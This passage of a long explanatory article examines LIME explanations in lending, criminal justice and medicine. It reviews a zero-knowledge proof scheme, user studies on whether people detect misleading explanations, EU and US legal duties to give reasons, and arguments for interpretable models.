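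In this system, the lender first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a string that doesn't reveal the model's weights but prevents the lender from later substituting different ones without being caught. The model's architecture, meaning its layout without the weights, is public.

The lender then sends each applicant a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof lets her verify that the lender did a calculation correctly without seeing the private numbers it used. It covers the main steps of LIME:

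1. The lender commits to a random number in advance, and the applicant supplies another. Together, the two numbers determine the perturbed points, so the lender can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation.
2. The proof confirms that the committed model produced the outputs for those points.
3. If the version of LIME uses distance weights, the proof checks them against a table of precomputed values, because the software can't easily handle exponentials.
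4. The proof confirms that the surrogate's coefficients are close to optimal. The lender supplies a lower bound on the quantity the regression minimises. If the surrogate's value is close to that bound, no other coefficients could do much better. This is cheaper than solving the regression again inside the proof.

For neural networks and standard LIME, the lender needed at most about a minute and a half to generate a proof on a server with 64 processors, and the applicant could verify it in 0.12 seconds. Generating a proof for BorderLIME, a variant that first searches for the nearest decision boundary, took nearly five minutes.

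These experiments used small models, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests. LIME used 300 perturbed points instead of the default 5,000, which makes the sampling noise about four times as large. The results show that the method works, but they don't establish what resources a lender would need to use it with a much larger model.

The system would stop a lender from inventing LIME coefficients or changing the kernel width for each applicant, but the lender could still commit to a convenient width at the start. In the revised loan example, the lender could choose the width at which income disappears from this applicant's explanation. Because the same width would apply to everyone, the lender would have less control over other applicants' explanations.

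A correctly computed LIME explanation can mislead even when the lender has chosen its settings honestly. In the same example, the default width gives income a coefficient of -0.10, which has the wrong sign for this applicant. A cryptographic proof would confirm that -0.10 was calculated correctly, which would give her more reason to believe a misleading number.

The proof doesn't reveal whether a model is scaffolded either. The lender can commit to the whole model, including the detector, and the LIME explanation is then accurate about how that model responds to perturbed points. A separate detector might be visible in the public architecture, but not every scaffolded model needs one.

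Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that *ExpProof* can't stop a lender from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. They say preventing this would require a cryptographic proof of how the lender trained the model, which other researchers have studied. Such a proof would protect applicants only if someone also checked that the training procedure and data were acceptable.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, though they leave open what access it would need. An auditor with the full model could test any record without relying on the lender's answers. A commitment would still be useful for confirming that the lender used the same model for real applicants. But the weights of a neural network don't directly show how it treats young people from the north, so the auditor would still have to test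 records like theirs or compare the decisions they actually received with other people's.

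## Whether people notice when an explanation misleads them

A misleading explanation does harm only if someone acts on it, so LIME's faults would matter less if readers usually noticed them. But a judge, a doctor or a loan officer may have only the explanation to go on, unlike an auditor who has the full model. Researchers have studied how students, data scientists, fraud analysts and doctors respond to explanations, though few of these experiments used LIME.

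### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence in LIME's favour comes from the 2016 paper that introduced it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

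In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right. The other two mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

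| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This flaw was unusually easy to see. Snow covers whole patches of a photograph, so LIME could highlight it, and people know that snow isn't part of a wolf. The classifier relied on snow throughout, so a few explanations were enough to show the pattern. Both of the classifier's mistakes also suggested that it was using snow, and 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the photographs a second time.

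The lender's rule against young northerners would be much harder to spot, because it affects few applicants and barely shows in LIME's explanations.

People without training in machine learning also did well when the flaw was obvious. Ribeiro and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, explanations of two classifiers. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". It scored 94% on held-out posts but 57% on web pages about atheism and Christianity. The other was trained on a cleaned version of the posts and scored 89% on the held-out posts and 69% on the web pages. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier, but most workers picked the better one after reading explanations of a few documents.

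In another experiment, workers marked words that they thought the worse classifier should ignore. Three rounds, each taking under four minutes, produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages. The workers knew enough about religion to see that a word like "Posting" was irrelevant, but a loan officer may not be sure whether a postcode is a legitimate sign of risk.

### Explanations that leave out race

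The students could find the snow because LIME's explanations included it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation omits the flaw. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court topped the list to include.

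The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates. They generated three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that imitated the whole model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender included? | Jail time and missed court dates included? | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted it |
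| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two students and could easily be due to chance. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance.

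The students were careful: nearly all of them rejected the model when they saw that it used race and gender, and their written reasons mostly concerned those two features. But they couldn't react to features that the explanation left out, and they couldn't tell from its high agreement with the model that anything was missing. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

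These explanations covered a whole model, so the percentages don't carry over directly to LIME. But scaffolding can also hide a model's use of race from LIME, so a reader who checks a LIME chart for forbidden features would probably be similarly reassured.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result makes sense because these students could ask about race directly. They still had to think of the question, and it is easier to think of asking about race in a bail decision than about a postcode rule that applies only to people under 25.

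### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared people who knew what kind of flaw to look for with people who didn't. They trained image models to rely on a spurious signal, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The signals were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

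The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights important pixels. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

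| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model, and that with a warning, only TCAV did. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating one point below the sound one, whereas people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a 3 is neutral, and a hospital could easily deploy a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

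Knowing what to look for can also produce false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely maps of important pixels matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, maps from a simple gradient-based method averaged 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. Someone who suspected that a model relied on the tag could have looked at a sound model's map and wrongly concluded that it did. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

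None of these methods was LIME, and all the tasks involved images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the more hopeful view that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals, and proposes a way to score methods on this task. But revealing a spurious signal helps only if the reader recognises it as a problem.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model trained on altered census data. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for generalized additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature and let the user plot each effect as a curve. The researchers asked them questions about the model and recorded who identified each problem.

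| Problem | What the researchers asked about | Identified by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data were from 1994 | Whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| The model made errors that needed diagnosing | How to improve accuracy, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Age was set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | How age relates to income | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns both recorded education | How each column relates to income | 3 of 11 |
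| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | How working hours relate to income | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer had three different names | How type of employer relates to income | 1 of 11 |

Participants did best when the question pointed to the problem. This fits the results on spurious signals, but the problems also differed in difficulty. For example, participants didn't need SHAP to see that data from 1994 were old. The experiment had no comparison group without an explanation tool, so it doesn't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding flaws.

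The evidence that people misread the tools is stronger. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and report that few could accurately describe what the charts showed, despite standard tutorials. They also report that participants tended to favour deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious. This happened even when the explanations were manipulated and nonsensical, though less often among more experienced data scientists.

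These experiments give some support to using explanations to check for a visible flaw that the reader already suspects, but much less to relying on them to find a flaw nobody suspects. The Mechanical Turk workers did find irrelevant words without being warned about them, so people can find an unsuspected flaw when it is common and plainly absurd, but biases in lending are often neither.

### Fraud analysts at work

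In most of these experiments, people judged a model as a whole. Professionals more often use a model's score to help decide individual cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three fraud analysts who reviewed real card payments to an online retailer. The study used only payments that had been hard for the retailer's model to classify. Half were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

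The analysts were right 62.0% of the time when they saw only the details of the payment, but 51.0% of the time when they also saw the model's score. Adding LIME's explanation to the score raised their accuracy to 58.6%, and adding SHAP's raised it to 59.7%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The gain with LIME was 7.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the results are compatible with a substantial benefit or none.

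LIME was also the method the analysts liked least. It used only 34 of the model's 111 features, compared with 89 for SHAP, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. Explanations that vary so little don't help an analyst tell cases apart.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate among such payments, about 15%, and let the analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

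Accuracy is a poor measure here, because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost to wrong decisions. They counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times its value and a wrongly declined sale as 0.8 times its value. If frauds and honest sales were the same size on average, approving everything would cost about 13% of possible revenue.

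| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Details, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

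The score made the analysts faster, but no explanation significantly improved their decisions. They caught 39% of the frauds with LIME and 49% with the score alone. The difference is about eight frauds out of 75 and could be due to chance.

LIME made the analysts more confident, but their decisions were no better. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone. This added confidence could harm an applicant if a misleading explanation made a loan officer less willing to reconsider a refusal.

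The analysts noticed that the fake explanations were poor. They rated the available information much lower and felt less confident than with real explanations. But their decisions were of about the same quality, and they did not refer more cases to a senior colleague. They could still see the payment details and the score, so they may have ignored the fake explanations. A plausible but false explanation would probably be harder to ignore than one about the seconds on a clock, but neither experiment tested this.

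Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. With 500 payments per condition and accuracy near 82%, the follow-up could reliably detect only a difference of at least about seven percentage points. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last, so practice may have affected the comparison.

### Doctors' preferences and decisions

In an early medical study described by Amarasinghe and colleagues, Lundberg and colleagues gave five anaesthetists a model with SHAP explanations and asked them to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better than they did unaided, but the improvement may have come entirely from the model's score, because the experiment had no condition in which they saw the score alone.

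Several recent studies asked clinicians which explanations they liked. In a pilot for *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians each reviewed three patient cases. On average, they rated SHAP's chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall 4.5 out of 5 and LIME's explanations 3.1. They criticised LIME as too technical or abstract to use without extra support. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) consulted 14 healthcare professionals in Bangladesh about a model of risk in pregnancy, and ten preferred an explanation that combined SHAP with readable rules.

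*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians considered how much blood to prepare before an operation. They found clinician-friendly explanations more acceptable, trustworthy and usable than raw SHAP charts.

These preferences are useful to designers, but they don't show whether doctors can recognise a misleading explanation. The fraud analysts rated the quality of LIME's information highly but made no better decisions with it. A clearer chart could even make a false explanation more persuasive. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which too much detail about how a model worked made people more likely to follow its mistakes, apparently because it overloaded them.

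Chatbots that explain a model need separate tests, because the chatbot's language model can add its own errors. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites a study in which 30 healthcare professionals reported that conversation helped them understand a model's assessments. Their reports suggest that the conversations seemed clear, but don't show whether the underlying SHAP or LIME values were right.

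Research on doctors' decisions is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations of features in the individual image than with explanations that used typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and experts did not benefit significantly. The clinicians who benefit most may therefore be the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

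Doctors' stated trust in an AI is an unreliable guide to how much they rely on it. Among 223 dermatologists who classified skin lesions, self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians could express scepticism about an AI's advice and still follow it. Other research from that year found that people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think before deciding.

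## Which high-stakes uses the evidence supports

The harm a misleading LIME chart can do depends on who reads it and why. Developers use explanations to look for faults in a model, and professionals use them when deciding cases. Someone denied a loan or parole wants reasons they can contest, and a regulator may accept explanations as evidence that a model is fair. The table gives an example of the harm an error could do in each setting.

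| Use | Who might gain from a misleading explanation | Lending | Criminal justice | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging by the developer | Usually nobody | A lender launches a model that relies on a data-entry code | A risk score reflects how carefully each district keeps records | A hospital sends home asthmatics with pneumonia |
| Advice to a professional | The seller of the software | A loan officer refuses someone who would have repaid | A judge detains someone who would have come back to court | A doctor chooses the wrong treatment |
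| Reasons for the person affected | Whoever made the decision | An applicant fixes the wrong problem and fails again | A prisoner never finds the wrong entry in his file | A patient can't contest her exclusion from a care programme |
| Proof of fairness | The model's owner | A regulator clears a lender that refuses young northerners | Courts keep using a biased score | Sicker patients go without extra care |

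### Finding faults during development

LIME is most useful to a developer, because she can test any weight that looks suspicious. If the explanation for a refused loan gives a large weight to a data-entry code, she can change the code on a few hundred real records, see whether the scores move and, if they do, retrain the model without it. If LIME was wrong, she has wasted only an afternoon of work. The Mechanical Turk workers who cleaned up the newsgroup classifier did something similar.

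LIME can help to find faults in a model, but it can't show that a model has none. A chart with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one. For example, the rule against young northerners produces a postcode bar of about 0.03, which is so small that most developers would overlook it.

American bank regulators give explanation methods a similar, limited role. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, alongside comparison with other models. It treats outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened, as a separate part of validation. A bank could use LIME to examine a credit model's design, but it would still need to compare the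 model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid.

LIME could easily meet this guidance, which sets no enforceable standard. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, also rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announces a coming request for information about how banks use AI.

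The guidance addresses conflicts of interest by recommending that independent experts challenge each model and have enough standing to force changes. It also warns that the people who build models and the people who validate them may have different incentives. A developer under pressure to launch might stop checking after one reassuring chart, without meaning to deceive anyone.

Models bought from vendors are a harder case. As the Federal Reserve notes, a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology, so querying the model may be one of the few ways to examine it. The vendor may not share the bank's interest in finding faults, and LIME is then as vulnerable to scaffolding as in any other audit.

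LIME itself arguably fits the guidance's definition of a model, because it applies statistical theory to turn data into estimates. A bank that took this view would validate LIME's explanations too, for example by comparing its coefficients with the results of direct queries.

### Advice to a professional

A doctor or a judge has one case to decide, often quickly, and can't retrain the model to test a suspicion. The seller of the software gains if an explanation makes the software's advice more convincing, whether or not the advice is good. LIME made the fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions, which suggests that explanations could have this effect.

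Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that hospitals should ask for evidence that a system works, not for explanations of its output. An explanation of a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing what in that area affected the output. The doctor then has to guess, and she will probably assume it was what she would have looked for. Doctors already use drugs such as paracetamol because trials have shown that they work, although researchers only partly understand how. On this view, a hospital should test an AI system on its own patients and at other hospitals, and should not require explanations.

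Validation can also miss dangerous errors, as the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk illustrates. Asthmatics in the records died less often because they were treated fastest, so the model's low scores for them would have looked correct in a test on held-out records or at any other hospital that treated asthmatics fastest. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have revealed the error, but only by putting patients at risk.

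*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) recounts how researchers discovered the problem because a separate model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death. This is good evidence for examining what a model has learned before anyone uses it, but not for showing a LIME chart to a doctor at the bedside. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors, so they disagree with the defenders of explanations mostly about bedside use.

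A trial could test that disagreement. Suppose doctors make the right decision 85% of the time with a model's score alone, and adding LIME raises this to 90%. A trial would need about 690 decisions with LIME and 690 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if the same few doctors made them all. A large hospital could run one before adding explanations to its software. Until someone finds a benefit, the evidence supports giving professionals a well-tested score and clear information about when it fails.

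Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act will require part of this. The company that supplies a high-risk AI system must make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. The 2026 amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed these rules. According to the National Law Review, the rules for credit assessment and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

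A LIME chart could form part of what Article 13 requires, but would hardly be enough. A loan officer who sees only the bars can't tell that a coefficient averages over thousands of invented applicants, or that another kernel width might reverse its sign. If the instructions had to explain this, many lenders might decide to leave the chart out.

### Reasons for the person affected: European law

A lender that refuses a loan applicant has an interest in giving reasons that the applicant won't contest. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is fully automated and affects them significantly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this amounts to a right to an explanation, which settled much of the debate.

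The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that implied very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was incorrect, since the actual assessment had rated her as unable to afford the contract. Nobody has shown that Dun & Bradstreet meant to deceive her, but the case is a real example of an explanation that didn't match the decision.

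The Court held that a company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

LIME does badly by that standard. Under the postcode rule, a 22-year-old from the north with a clean payment record has a default risk of 0.5, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.4. If she lived elsewhere, her risk would be 0.2 and the lender would approve her. But LIME's coefficient for her postcode is only 0.03. If she subtracted that from her score, she would get 0.47 and wrongly conclude that the lender would have refused her wherever she lived.

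The lender could correctly determine whether a different postcode would have changed the applicant's result by changing it and running the model once. This result is much easier to explain to her than a LIME bar chart. But the lender can still choose which change to mention. It could truthfully tell her that an older applicant would have been approved, and not mention the postcode.

The judgment also affects who can check explanations. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to release scores from the six months before and after the woman's assessment, all calculated by the same rule. She could then have compared her explanation with other people's results, much as in the audits that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse. The Court did not give her an automatic right to such records. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data,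 it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The authority is therefore much better placed than she is to find out whether the explanation is true.

The right only partly covers decisions that involve a person. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision when the lender relied heavily on it. But the right probably doesn't cover a doctor's decision if she weighs a model's advice against her own examination. When police and courts handle data for criminal cases, a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR.

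Article 86 of the AI Act fills some of these gaps. It gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this includes decisions in which a person acted on the system's output. The right covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and many uses in criminal justice. It doesn't cover a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

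LIME could supply at most part of such an explanation. It describes how the model's score responds to altered records, but an applicant is also entitled to know what the loan officer did with the score. She could not learn from LIME's coefficients that he overruled the model, or that he considered only whether the score was above 0.4.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus didn't amend the article, and most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026 (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). However, the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111 (Council of the European Union, 2026), the Act covers systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

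Read literally, this means that applicants refused by a private lender's existing credit model have no rights under Article 86 today, and may never have any if the lender doesn't change the model's design much. A court could take a broader view, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

### Reasons for the person affected: American law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

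LIME has a better chance of meeting this duty, because a notice must name the right factors but not the size of their effects. For the 22-year-old, only the coefficients for her postcode and her age count against her, at about 0.03 each. LIME badly understates both effects, but a notice that listed "area of residence" and "age" would name the correct reasons.

LIME does worse for the 45-year-old who lives in the north and has missed two payments. It correctly ranks missed payments first, at 0.5, but ranks her postcode second, at 0.03, although moving house would have changed nothing. A lender that copied the chart's top two features into its letter would give her a false second reason. The lender could avoid this by querying the model directly to test each proposed reason and dropping any that made no difference.

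The commentary approves two methods for choosing reasons, and any other that gives substantially similar results. One of the two picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. This makes sense for a traditional scorecard, in which each factor adds its own points, but even then LIME can rank the factors differently.

In this example, each factor adds separately to the predicted risk, and everyone in the same category gets the same number of points.

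| Factor | Share of applicants in her category | Her extra risk compared with the average applicant | LIME coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card debt in the top quarter | 25% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| No savings account | 80% | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The approved method ranks card debt first, but LIME ranks the lack of a savings account first. Most applicants have no savings account, so the average already includes most of that factor's effect, while LIME compares the applicant only with the 20% who have one. KernelSHAP would give 0.09 for card debt and 0.03 for the lack of a savings account, in line with the approved method. The difference matters little if the notice lists both factors, but it could leave a principal reason off a short list.

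For several years, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had published its own view of how these rules apply to complicated models. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that the duty to give reasons also applied to lenders that use complex algorithms. The circular also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A second circular, released in September 2023 (CFPB, 2023), dealt with lenders that pick reasons from a sample form even when those reasons don't accurately describe the decision.

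The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The withdrawal didn't repeal Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender that sends an inaccurate LIME explanation still risks breaking the rule, though it has less reason to expect the bureau to take action.

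Defendants have weaker rights than borrowers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence although the judge had seen a COMPAS risk score whose calculation its developer kept secret. The court required future reports containing such scores to warn judges of the scores' limits, including the secrecy. A LIME chart would have given Loomis some idea of which answers had raised his score, but the developer would have had a commercial reason to defend the score, and Loomis couldn't have queried the model to check the chart.

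### Proof of fairness to a regulator

A lender under investigation has the most to gain from a misleading explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of black-box models can't serve their legal purpose when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. There is often no single correct explanation to compare with the lender's. The lender also chooses the method and its settings, and the applicant can't test either. A legal duty to explain could even help a dishonest lender, who could cite the explanations as proof of compliance.

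One could reply that an explanation can be valuable even if nobody believes it, because it commits the provider to a claim. Dun & Bradstreet told the Austrian customer that her credit was good. This contradicted its actual assessment, and the contradiction helped her case for more information. Without a duty to explain, the firm would not have given her that account.

This reply works only for claims that somebody can check. A regulator with access to the model can test "We would have approved you at a different address" in seconds. But LIME can correctly report a coefficient of 0.03 for postcode even when the postcode decides the case. The reply therefore supports a duty to give testable reasons, but gives little support for using LIME. Bordt and colleagues' objection still applies wherever the provider runs the explanation method and nobody outside can query the model.

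A faithful explanation can also miss unfairness that doesn't come from using a sensitive feature. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. Race was not one of its inputs. The model predicted future medical costs, and the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this gap would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

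Even a completely accurate LIME chart for this model might have listed only past costs, diagnoses and similar items. The researchers found the bias by comparing patients' scores with their health, a form of outcome audit.

Outcome audits don't settle every dispute either. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that, among Florida defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labeled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, so somebody still has to decide which kind of equality the law requires. Even so, both sides based their arguments on what had happened to real defendants.

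Regulators also need to know which group each person belongs to. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask about race, with exceptions such as mortgages, so auditors of other loans may have to estimate it from names and addresses. In Europe, the Council of the European Union's text of the Omnibus adds an Article 4a, which lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Many companies are allowed but not required to do this, so a lender that wants to hide bias may choose not to test for it.

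LIME can't make up for missing data about race. If race isn't one of the model's inputs, it can't appear in LIME's chart, even if the model affects racial groups differently.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) proposes that nobody should use a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She points out that an explanation can't match a black-box model perfectly, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong.

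The postcode lender's model has only three parts, and a regulator who could read them would find the rule against young northerners at once. The rule is hard to detect only if the regulator treats the model as a black box.

Rudin also describes how secrecy and complexity hide ordinary mistakes. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was denied parole despite an excellent record of rehabilitation, and later found an error in the answers behind his COMPAS score. A prisoner can dispute a wrong answer more effectively if he can work out how much it changed his score.

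Rudin's example of a readable alternative to COMPAS predicts rearrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. Many people would object to judging defendants by age and sex, but they can see that this rule does so, whereas the public has had to infer how COMPAS uses such factors. ProPublica fitted a regression to COMPAS scores and concluded that they were higher for black defendants even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a nonlinear way, so the regression may have attributed part of age's effect to race. Nobody outside the company could settle the dispute by checking this surrogate model against the original.

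Her proposal depends on whether readable models are less accurate. The table gives results from Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) and from Caruana and colleagues. The medical results use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction | Readable model | Less readable model |
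| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrest within two years | 67% accuracy, from age and number of past convictions | 65% accuracy, COMPAS |
| Death from pneumonia | AUC of 0.86, additive model with some pairs of features | AUC of 0.85, random forest |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC of 0.78, additive model with some pairs of features | AUC of 0.77, random forest |

Doctors can inspect every part of the additive models, including a small chart for each important pair of features. In credit, a Duke University team that included Rudin entered a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO, which asked for a black-box model with an explanation. The team instead submitted a readable model and reported that it was about as accurate as the black-box models they had tried.

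These results make it hard to defend a black-box model for tabular data when nobody has tried a simpler one. They don't prove that a comparably accurate simple model always exists. Rudin argues that when many different models perform almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. This is plausible for noisy outcomes such as rearrest, but less convincing for X-rays or free text, where the raw inputs are pixels and words and a short list of rules usually performs much worse.

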